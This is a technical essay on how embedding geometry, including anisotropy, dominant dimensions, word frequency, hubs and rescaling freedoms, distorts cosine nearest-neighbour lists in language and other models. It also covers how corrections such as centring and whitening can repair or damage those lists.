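A language model can replace human judges only if its judgments agree with theirs on the same task. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested this on features inside a language model, using an intruder test in which judges had to pick out the one text that did not activate a feature from several that did. People found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.85. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each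 other, at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80.

In *NormasTCU* (2026), which had people and models judge search results in Brazilian Portuguese, the models did worse. Kappa was 0.55–0.73 between people and 0.63–0.91 between model judges, but mostly 0.41–0.60 between a model and a person. The models called too many results relevant. High agreement among model judges therefore doesn't prove they are right, since they can share a bias. The judges included small models such as gpt-5-mini, so stronger ones may do better, but the only way to find out is to check them against a sample of human ratings.

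Even a judge that agrees with people may be responding to something superficial. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran an intruder test on features of a model that predicts protein structures. The language model judge found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, while a simple rule that only compared which amino acids were highlighted found it in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed the judge's test, 16 also passed the rule's, so most of what the judge recognised as meaningful was the same amino acids repeating.

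## Finding and correcting distortions in the space

The arrangement of a whole set of vectors can also make a neighbour list misleading. Four distortions are common: an offset that all vectors share, a few dimensions with very large values, differences in word frequency, and hubs. Each needs its own test, because correcting one can leave another in place.

### A shared offset

Suppose a model's vectors have three entries, and the third is close to 3 for every item. The query is q = (1, 0, 3), and the pool contains a = (3, 0, 3) and b = (0, 0.2, 3). Using only the first two entries, the cosine with q is 1 for a and 0 for b. With the third entry included, it is 12/(3.162 × 4.243) = 0.894 for a and 9/(3.162 × 3.007) = 0.947 for b, so b ranks first.

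The offset raises both cosines, but this alone would not reverse the order. To see what does, write each vector as m + u, where m is the offset and u is the item's own part, at right angles to m. Then

cos = (|m|² + u·u′) / (√(|m|² + |u|²) × √(|m|² + |u′|²)).

If u′ had the same length for every pool item, the ranking would depend only on u·u′, and the offset would not affect it. In the example, u′, the item's own part, has length 3 for a but only 0.2 for b. Item b is almost pure offset, so it points nearly the same way as everything else that contains the offset.

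The usual test for anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to crowd into a few directions, is the mean cosine of random pairs. This mean is near 0 when vectors spread evenly in all directions, and a much higher value suggests anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, random words had a mean cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of one word in the last layer would therefore be below the average for random words. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's random-pair average from its scores. This makes layers easier to compare but leaves neighbour lists unchanged, because every score in a layer falls by the same amount.

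Average cosine similarity varies widely between models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports means of 0.059 for word2vec, 0.192 for GloVe and 0.997 for GPT-2. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found averages of about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral but about 0.8 for Pythia. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore be high in Llama but below average in Pythia.

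Centring corrects the distortion directly by subtracting the pool's mean vector from the query and every pool item. If the first two entries in the example average zero over the pool, the mean is (0, 0, 3), and centring restores the right order.

### Offsets between audio and text

Some items have higher cosines with almost everything than other items do. The table gives invented cosines between a model's average vectors for recordings and for written descriptions.

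| | Text "dog" | Text "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of dogs | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Recordings of cats | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The text "cat" is nearest to both the cat and the dog recordings. But its mean cosine with all the recordings is 0.62, against 0.52 for the text "dog". Subtracting each text's mean leaves the cat recordings with 0.10 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog", and the dog recordings with −0.10 for "cat" and −0.08 for "dog", so the correct text now ranks first for both kinds of recording.

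Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, measured such offsets in three models that take audio as well as text. They covered animal sounds, emotions, speaker gender and spoken languages. For each label, they averaged the activations of the model's neurons over recordings and, separately, over descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry". They then split each cosine M between audio label i and text label j into

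M_ij = α_i + β_j + δ[i = j] + ε_ij.

Here α_i is the offset of the audio label, β_j is the offset of the text label, δ is the bonus for a matching pair, and ε_ij is the remainder. In the dog and cat table, the row offsets account for 76% of the variation, the column offsets for 23% and matching for 1%.

Across the 12 combinations of model and task, offsets unrelated to matching made up 88–100% of the variation in cosine. Matching accounted for at most 9.7%, and for less than 2% in every task except animal sounds. These figures don't show how many neighbour lists would be wrong, because the paper reports row and column offsets together, and an audio label's own offset raises its cosine with every text equally, so it cannot change its ranking of the texts.

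The models did link audio and text. Lin and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the other labels from each label's activations, kept the 100 or 200 neurons that stood out most, and compared these sets between audio and text. Whether the labels matched now explained 9–92% of the variation, more than with cosine in every combination. The researchers also shifted the shared neurons in a direction computed from text alone while the model processed audio. For 42 of 72 labels, this produced the target answer significantly more often than shifting random neurons did. With this kind of shift, one model reported "happy" for every silent recording.

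The comparison with cosine isn't quite fair, because the neuron method subtracts a baseline and discards most neurons, while the cosines were computed from uncentred vectors with every neuron included. Cosines of centred vectors would show how much of the failure came from the offset, but the paper does not report them.

### A few dominant dimensions

A cosine is a sum over dimensions, so it can be split into contributions. Dimension i contributes

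u_i v_i / (|u| |v|).

In the offset example, the third entry contributes all of b's 0.947. For a, it contributes 0.671 and the first entry 0.224.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also recomputed the cosines after removing the largest contributors. The last two columns give the share of the variation in the original cosines that the recomputed cosines explain.

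| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top dimension | Explained without the top 1 | Explained without the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

A dimension can have a large mean, a large variance or both. GPT-2's top dimension supplies most of the mean cosine, but the other 767 dimensions still explain 82% of the differences between pairs, so the top dimension acts mostly as an offset. In BERT's layer 11, a single dimension largely determines which pairs look similar. Centring removes the mean of such a dimension but not its variance. A dimension with a mean near zero and a very large variance is easy to miss because it hardly raises the mean cosine.

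The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In most layers of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. A neighbour list from such a layer may therefore group items by their position in the input. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions in the last layer to zero, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed.

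Some extreme dimensions carry information rather than noise. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) found a few dimensions whose removal sharply lowered a language model's accuracy on algebra questions, and others that were active mainly for particular school subjects.

The problem also depends on the model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared how models represent negation in different languages. Removing the largest dimension changed the mean cosine by at most 0.002 in Qwen and Llama, but in two Gemma 3 models that dimension had inflated the cosines substantially. In one case, removing it raised the mean from 0.540 to 0.642, because it had contributed unevenly across languages.

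The simplest correction is standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. It brought the cosines closer to the ratings in nearly every layer of every model; the exceptions were BERT's early layers. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose word meaning, but after standardising, these layers did about as well as the middle ones.

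### Finding out what drives a match

Each dimension's contribution to a cosine similarity can expose a dominant dimension, but it rarely explains a match, because a single raw dimension seldom has a clear meaning. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024, *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*) centred and whitened GloVe's 300-dimensional word vectors, then rotated them using independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The rotation preserves every cosine but changes how much each axis contributes to it.

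After this treatment, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. One axis, which the researchers named "spectrum" after its highest-scoring words, contributes 0.296 of this, or 61%. The next largest contributions are 0.030 from "chemistry" and 0.022 from "function words". Principal component analysis (PCA), which orders axes by variance, gives the same total but divides it into small contributions from many axes that are hard to name.

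With 300 axes, some contributions will be large by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated p-values from the distribution of contributions for unrelated vectors, then multiplied each by 300 to correct for testing 300 axes. For this pair, only "spectrum" and "chemistry" had corrected p-values below 0.05, while "function words" had 0.051. The test can show that an axis contributes more than expected by chance, but a person still has to name the axis by reading a short list of words.

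### When anisotropy matters

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. One measure replaces each entry in a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the ranks of the two vectors. An entry of 180 among entries near 1 then counts only as the highest rank.

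The share of total variance in the single most variable dimension predicted how much the best alternative to cosine would improve the rank correlation with the datasets' labels. In the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, the improvement was only 0.001. In the other nine it was 0.055, and the rank-based measure alone gained 0.053. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension. The mean cosine of random pairs predicted the improvement less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69 against 0.95 for the variance share, which fits the earlier point that an offset alone may do little harm.

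Parupudi then removed the ten directions of highest variance. In the nine crowded encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the improvement didn't come from having fewer dimensions. In the well-spread encoders, the same correction lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because the leading directions there carried information about meaning. The datasets contain scored sentence pairs rather than neighbour lists, so the gain may differ in size for retrieval. The diagnostic takes seconds to compute and is worth running on hidden states from any language model not trained for similarity.

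Some researchers regard anisotropy as useful. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making language models' vectors less evenly spread during fine-tuning improved performance on a broad range of tasks. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that a more even spread tends to help with similarity tasks but not necessarily with clustering.

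The disagreement comes partly from measurement. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that the usual measures, including the mean cosine, are inaccurate. It proposes a score that ignores the mean and measures only how evenly variance fills the space, so vectors with a large offset can still count as perfectly even. A model's performance on other tasks doesn't show whether its vectors suit a neighbour check, because a model can work well with vectors that cosine similarity compares badly.

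### Word frequency

Frequency affects static word vectors and hidden states differently. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that the static vectors of words with similar frequency have higher cosines than the words' meanings justify. A rare word's nearest neighbours may therefore be mostly other rare words.

In hidden states, cosine understates the similarity of common words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. They predicted "same" when the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54% as having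 the same meaning, but the cosine threshold predicted only 25%. The effect remained after controlling for the number of senses a word has, so the greater ambiguity of common words doesn't fully explain it.

Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each of 39,621 words, they measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of ten uses. The radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (correlation 0.62). A bigger ball covers a wider range of angles as seen from the origin, so fewer of its points lie within a given angle of some other vector. They worked this argument out only in two dimensions, and it does not explain why different uses of a common word have low similarity with each other.

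Adding a bonus for frequency to cosine similarity raised the share of variation it explained in human ratings of word pairs only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) instead shrinks the vector lengths in the cosine's denominator by an amount that depends on frequency.

Another approach is to change the vectors, as in *All-but-the-Top* (2017), which subtracts the mean and removes the few directions with the most variance. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that these directions are removed because they seem to encode word frequency, which arguably has little to do with meaning. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, 2024) points out that most such corrections count every word in the vocabulary equally, although a few words make up much of any text. Weighting each word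 by its frequency when computing the mean and variances gave better results than established methods.

For a neighbour check, controlling frequency in the design is often safer than correcting the vectors. The matched item and the distractor should be about equally common, and scores should be reported separately for rare and common queries. One can test whether frequency affects the lists by correlating each query's log frequency with the average log frequency of its neighbours. The correlation would be close to zero if the neighbours were random.

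### Hubs

The k-occurrence of an item x, written N_k(x), is the number of queries that have x among their k nearest neighbours. If every item in the pool serves once as a query, the average k-occurrence is exactly k. The skewness of these counts measures how unequal they are:

skewness = average of ((N_k(x) − μ)/σ)³,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Take ten items with k = 1. If two items have a count of 0, six have 1 and two have 2, the skewness is 0. If six have 0, three have 1 and one has 7, the mean is still 1, but the skewness is 2.4, and the item with 7 is a hub.

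Hubs can arise because distances concentrate in high dimensions. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. With more dimensions, this sum grows faster than its random variation, so all distances become nearly equal in relative terms. For points with 300 independent, normally distributed entries of variance 1, squared distances average 600, and the squared distances from a typical query to other points have a standard deviation of about 42.

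In this situation, being slightly closer to the centre of the data gives a point a large advantage. A typical point has a squared distance of 300 from the centre. A point at 250 has an average squared distance of 550 to the others instead of 600, which makes it more than one standard deviation closer than average to a typical query. In three dimensions, most queries have some close points that rank above the central ones, but in 300 dimensions no points are close, so central points fill many of the nearest-neighbour lists.

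For cosine similarity, the central items are those that point along the mean direction. In the offset example, b is one of them. A new query, (−3, 0, 3), has the opposite first entry to a, but its nearest neighbour is again b, with a cosine of 0.71.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that the skewness of k-occurrence rises with the number of dimensions. Hubs are also common in real image embeddings. The mildest case that *GICDM* (2026) reports is DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet photographs, where the top 1% of pictures appeared in more than four times as many lists of five nearest neighbours as the average picture, and another 10% appeared in none.

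Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models. They used 50,000 20-word excerpts from each of three text collections and called an item a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100 with k = 10. The table shows results for one collection, Pile10k. The searches among excerpts and vocabulary vectors rank neighbours exactly as cosine does.

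| Model | Hubs among excerpts (highest k-occurrence) | Hubs among vocabulary vectors (highest k-occurrence) | Accuracy when the predicted token is a hub | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 156 (455) | 213 (480) | 39% | 28% |
| OLMo | 41 (220) | 2 (153) | 39% | 29% |
| OPT | 180 (707) | 131 (17,868) | 37% | 26% |
| Mistral | 201 (596) | 42 (5,908) | 38% | 27% |
| Llama | 34 (164) | 157 (9,633) | 40% | 31% |

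Among the vocabulary vectors (here, the unembeddings), the hubs were mostly junk, such as a line break followed by 44 spaces, the fragment "neighb", or a filler entry called "madeupword0000". Among excerpts, the hubs tended to appear in the neighbour lists of texts with unrelated meanings, though this is based on reading examples, not on a score.

Next-token prediction, the comparison the model itself performs, also produced about 500 hubs per model. These were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their k-occurrence followed their frequency in the text being predicted. For Pythia on Pile10k, k-occurrence had a correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies from Pile10k and 0.25 with those from a collection of novels. All five models were right more often when they predicted a hub, so removing these hubs would make the predictions worse. A high k-occurrence is therefore a reason to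 inspect an item before treating it as an error.

The number of dimensions can't fully explain the hubs. Pythia's vectors had the same number of dimensions throughout training, but the number of hubs among the Pile10k excerpts under a cosine ranking rose from zero after 512 steps to 71 after 4,000 and 156 at the end. Training must therefore have changed how the vectors were spread out.

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the corrections into centring and scaling, and reports that scaling works better for searches between pictures and text. Local scaling, for example, divides the squared distance between two items by σ_x σ_y, where σ is an item's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The query's σ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a hub has a squared distance of 1.0 from the query and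 σ = 0.8, while an ordinary item has a squared distance of 1.1 and σ = 1. Dividing by each item's σ gives 1.25 for the hub and 1.10 for the ordinary item, so the ordinary item now ranks ahead of the hub.

### What a correction may destroy

Whitening rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. This greatly reduces anisotropy. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, the mean cosine of random pairs fell to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models. But a direction may have high variance because it separates the categories under study, and whitening shrinks that direction relative to the others. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, showed that embeddings cannot be spread perfectly evenly if they form clusters. A purity score measures those clusters, so whitening may lower it.

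Suppose vectors have 100 dimensions, each with random variation of variance 1, and two categories are centred at +5 and −5 along the first dimension. Two items have an expected cosine of about 0.20 if they share a category and −0.20 if they don't, with a scatter of about 0.1, so most near neighbours come from the right category. The first dimension has a total variance of 26, which whitening reduces to 1. The expected cosines then become 0.01 and −0.01 with the same scatter, so the nearest neighbours are close to random. A linear probe could still separate the categories as well as before.

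| Correction | What it removes | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | The shared offset | Whatever all items in the pool have in common |
| Standardising | Offset and unequal variances of single dimensions | A category difference that lies along a few dimensions; it also enlarges noise in nearly constant ones |
| Whitening | Offset, unequal variances and correlations | Category differences in any high-variance direction; it also enlarges noise in the weakest ones |
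| Removing top components | Offset and the directions with the most variance | Any property those directions encode, completely |
| Local scaling | Much of the advantage of hubs | The high rank of items that really are typical of many others |

Centring is the mildest of these corrections, but its effect depends on the pool. If the pool contains only goalkeepers, centring removes everything they share, because that is part of the mean vector. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, centring improved most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few dimensions have very high variance.

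Removing top components requires choosing how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following the rule of thumb of one per hundred dimensions, but similarities from the last layer of RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human ratings. Removing only one worked better for that layer, while no number helped much in the last layer of GPT-2. Whitening needs far more vectors than dimensions because it has to estimate the variance in every direction. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 items, many directions have no measured variance, so whitening would divide by zero without a further adjustment.

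A reasonable approach is to run the diagnostics first and then apply the mildest correction that addresses the problem found. The correction, like k, has to be chosen before anyone scores the neighbour lists against labels. The untrained network and the surface-feature baseline need the same correction as the trained model, or the comparison is unfair.

A study should report results before and after the correction, along with the overlap between the two sets of neighbour lists. If purity rises from 0.30 to 0.45 after centring while the untrained network's purity stays at 0.20, the offset was probably hiding information that the vectors contain. If purity falls from 0.45 to chance after one dimension is removed, the next step is to find out whether that dimension encodes the property itself or something else, such as the item's position in the sentence.

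## Why the same model can have different neighbours

The corrections in the previous section change a neighbour list by altering vectors after training. Rewriting a model's internal vectors can also change the list, even if every output stays the same. Training compares a model's outputs with data, so it may not fully determine the internal coordinates.

In a small film recommender, for example, each film and each viewer has a vector with two entries, and the dot product of the two vectors predicts how much the viewer will like the film. A second version of the model triples the first entry of every film vector and divides the first entry of every viewer vector by three.

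| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Film q | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Film a | (2, −1) | (6, −1) |
| Film b | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Predicted scores for q, a and b | 8, 4 and 7 | 8, 4 and 7 |
| Cosine of q and a | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Cosine of q and b | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The film nearest to q is b in version 1 and a in version 2. The two versions make the same predictions for every possible viewer, so no amount of data on viewers' tastes could show which is right.

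### Rescaling in matrix factorisation

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this freedom in matrix factorisation, the family of models that includes the film example. Their data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row of k numbers per item. Each row of B is an item's embedding, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed.

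Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large numbers. Steck and colleagues compared two common objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² (first objective)

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) (second objective)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ, so AD and BD⁻¹ are as good a solution as A and B. D multiplies each dimension of the user vectors by a factor and divides that dimension of the item vectors by the same factor. The predictions stay the same, but the cosine between two items depends on D.

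The effect is most extreme in the full-rank case, where the embeddings have as many dimensions as items. The best product is then VSVᵀ, where the rows of V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(1 + λ/σ²). Each σ measures the strength of one pattern in the data. Getting embeddings from this product requires dividing S between A and B. If all of S goes into A, then B = V, and any two different items have a cosine of 0. Each item is then similar only to itself, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result".

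Two items are enough to show this effect. Let V have rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and let S have entries 0.9 and 0.1. A user who has consumed only item 1 gets a score of 0.5 for item 1 and 0.4 for item 2, so the model links the items closely. But the cosine between the items' embeddings depends on how much of S is included in B.

| Part of S in B | Item embeddings | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
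| None | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| Square root | (0.67, 0.22) and (0.67, −0.22) | 0.80 |
| All | (0.64, 0.07) and (0.64, −0.07) | 0.98 |

The second objective removes this freedom because it penalises the two sets of vectors separately. If a user entry and an item entry have to multiply to 4, the pair 2 and 2 has a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, while 4 and 1 has a penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. Only one division of S minimises the total penalty, and the vectors can then change only by rotation, which leaves all cosines unchanged.

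The second objective gives a unique answer by selecting the division with the smallest vectors, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether this is the best measure of how similar two items are. The first objective also matters in practice. It is equivalent to training with dropout, which randomly hides parts of the input, and it predicted held-out data better than the second in earlier experiments that they cite.

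Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained 50-dimensional embeddings. Three moderate rescalings of one solution produced very different patterns of cosines between items. Steck and colleagues compared these patterns by eye, so the simulation shows that the cosines vary but not how many neighbours change.

### An invertible matrix between two layers

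Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied the same idea to hidden states. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ changes nothing further on, because (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh. D can be any invertible matrix, so it may mix entries as well as rescale them. The cosine of two hidden states u and v becomes

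uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu × vᵀGv), where G = DᵀD.

If D is a rotation, G is the identity matrix and the cosine stays the same. Cosines change more when D stretches some directions much more than others. The condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, measures this unevenness and equals 1 for a rotation.

Cain tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, Cain compared the ten nearest neighbours before and after inserting a matrix and undoing its effect in the final classifier. The last column gives the number of shared neighbours, calculated from the Jaccard index with the formula in the section on scoring.

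| Test | Mean change in cosine | Jaccard index | Shared neighbours out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.133 | 0.72 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.72 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, condition number 20 | 0.081 | 0.63 | 7.7 |

All predictions stayed the same. At a condition number of 20, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of queries.

The Jaccard index of 0.72 means that two lists of ten neighbours share about 8.4 items, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the roughly 28% that Cain infers. Because 0.72 is an average over queries, the average overlap may be somewhat lower than 8.4, but it can't be below 7.2, so at most 28% of the neighbours changed.

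The cosines changed more than twice as much for digits as in the first CIFAR-10 test, yet the overlap between neighbour lists was almost the same. The average change in cosine is therefore a poor guide to how much neighbour lists change. The lists depend on small differences between the closest candidates, while most pairs in the average are not close.

Cain inserted the matrices by hand, so these experiments show that the lists can change, but not how often training would produce such a difference. Many layers also allow less freedom than the derivation suggests. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative entries to zero. Tripling an entry before ReLU triples it afterwards, which the next layer can undo, but it generally can't undo mixing entries, because ReLU doesn't preserve their sums. For example, 1 and −1 add up to 0, but ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

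*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that a ReLU layer permits only reordering its entries and rescaling each by a positive factor. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, permit nothing beyond reordering and rescaling. So if a layer ends in ReLU, most of Cain's matrices add an extra linear step to the network, and the original design could not have learned the result. But rescaling is still possible, and it is enough to change the neighbours, as the film example shows.

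### Adding one vector to every unembedding

Softmax classifiers, which include most language models and image classifiers, have a further freedom. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, adds the same vector c to all unembeddings. Each label's score then becomes

f(x)·(g(y) + c) = f(x)·g(y) + f(x)·c.

The added term f(x)·c is the same for every label, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum, and the probabilities don't change.

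Suppose two labels have the unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their dot product is 1 and their squared lengths are both 1.25, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. The table shows the effect of two shifts, with scores for the hidden state (2, 1).

| Vector added to all labels | First label | Second label | Cosine | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 | 2.5 and 2 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 | 0.25 and −0.25 |
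| (0, −1.5) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 and 0.5 |

The first score is always 0.5 higher than the second, so if these are the only two labels, the first gets a probability of 0.62 each time. Nielsen proved that the same can be done for any two labels in any softmax classifier. Subtracting the midpoint of two unembeddings from both makes them point in opposite directions, and then shifting both far enough along the line that joins them makes them point in the same direction. The Euclidean distance between the labels stays the same, because c cancels in the difference between two unembeddings.

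Centring removes this ambiguity. Adding c to every unembedding also adds c to their mean, so subtracting the mean gives the same vectors whatever c was. But Nielsen points out that two labels can both have high probability for the same input even if their centred unembeddings have a low cosine, and that this can still happen when the unembeddings' lengths are fixed. For example, four labels could have the unembeddings a = (0.96, 0.28), b = (−0.96, 0.28), c = (0.96, −0.28) and d = (−0.96, −0.28), which have mean zero and all have length 1. For the hidden state (0, 20), a and b score 5.6, while c and d score −5.6. So a and b each get a probability of about 0.5 although their cosine is −0.84, and c gets less than 0.00001 although its cosine with a is 0.84. This happens because probabilities also depend on the hidden states, which a comparison of unembeddings leaves out.

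A later workshop paper, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), found that cosines between differences of unembeddings are more informative than cosines between the unembeddings themselves. A softmax classifier ranks label a above label b when f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) is positive, where f(x) is the input's embedding and g(a) and g(b) are the labels' unembeddings. The cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the labels are possible.

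The cosines between unembeddings don't determine which labels can rank first. If two labels have the unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each. It ranks first for the hidden state (1, 1), where it scores 2 and the others score 1 each. Moving it to (0.5, 0.5) leaves all the cosines the same, but its score is then always the average of the other two, so it can never rank first alone.

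The result doesn't mean that cosines of differences measure probability, because it concerns which rankings are possible, not how often they occur. Multiplying the unembeddings by an invertible matrix, and undoing this in the hidden states, also changes these cosines but leaves the same rankings possible. Nielsen and Grivas found that for sigmoid classifiers, which decide separately whether each label applies, the ordinary cosines between unembeddings are enough to determine which combinations of labels the model can predict. Adding a vector to every unembedding would change the outputs of a sigmoid classifier, including word2vec trained with negative sampling. Word2vec's vectors can still be rescaled, because its training uses only dot products between two sets of vectors, so rescaling one set can be undone in the other.

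### Equal and nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review an identifiability theorem, which describes how far a softmax classifier's outputs determine its last-layer vectors. Suppose two models with the same number of dimensions give every label the same probability for every input, and their hidden states and the differences between their unembeddings each span the whole space. Then the models' final hidden states can differ only by an invertible matrix, and their unembeddings only by the matching inverse and a shift. A linear probe can adapt to such a matrix by changing its weights, so both models have the same linearly decodable properties, but their cosine neighbours can still differ.

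The theorem requires identical outputs, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues also examined models whose outputs are nearly identical. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of two models' probabilities and is 0 when they are equal. In their construction, all unembeddings have the same length, and the second model uses the same vectors as the first but assigns them to different labels. Each hidden state moves with its most likely label. When the unembeddings are long, that label gets nearly all the probability, so rearranging the other labels around it adds little to the divergence.

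As the length of the unembeddings increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states stayed at or below 0.001. This correlation is 1 when an invertible matrix maps one set of vectors to the other. Two models can therefore agree almost perfectly on their outputs even when no matrix comes close to turning one model's hidden states into the other's.

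To look for the same effect in practice, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final hidden states. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every retraining, but in one model trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two models had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs differed substantially. The example shows that models with similar test losses can have different neighbours, but not how often this happens when models have almost the same outputs. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where each class has room for only two close neighbours. In a separate experiment with simulated data, wider networks had more similar hidden states across retrainings.

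In the 2026 follow-up *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen and colleagues found a distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar hidden states up to an invertible matrix. It compares the models' centred scores, so differences between very unlikely labels also count. They proved that if no probability falls below some minimum τ, the squared distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, but this bound is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002, so a KL divergence of 0.001 would only guarantee a squared distance below about 23,000.

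This matters for distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's scores preserved more of its linearly decodable concepts than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. Even if the scores matched perfectly, the student's embeddings could still differ from the teacher's by an invertible matrix, so their nearest neighbours could differ too.

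### How training chooses coordinates

Training favours some of the coordinates that the derivations allow over others. For a product PQᵀ, gradient flow (an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps) keeps PᵀP − QᵀQ constant. If the initial weights are tiny, this difference starts near zero and stays there, so the factors P and Q end up balanced. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) established this kind of balancing for a broad class of deep networks.

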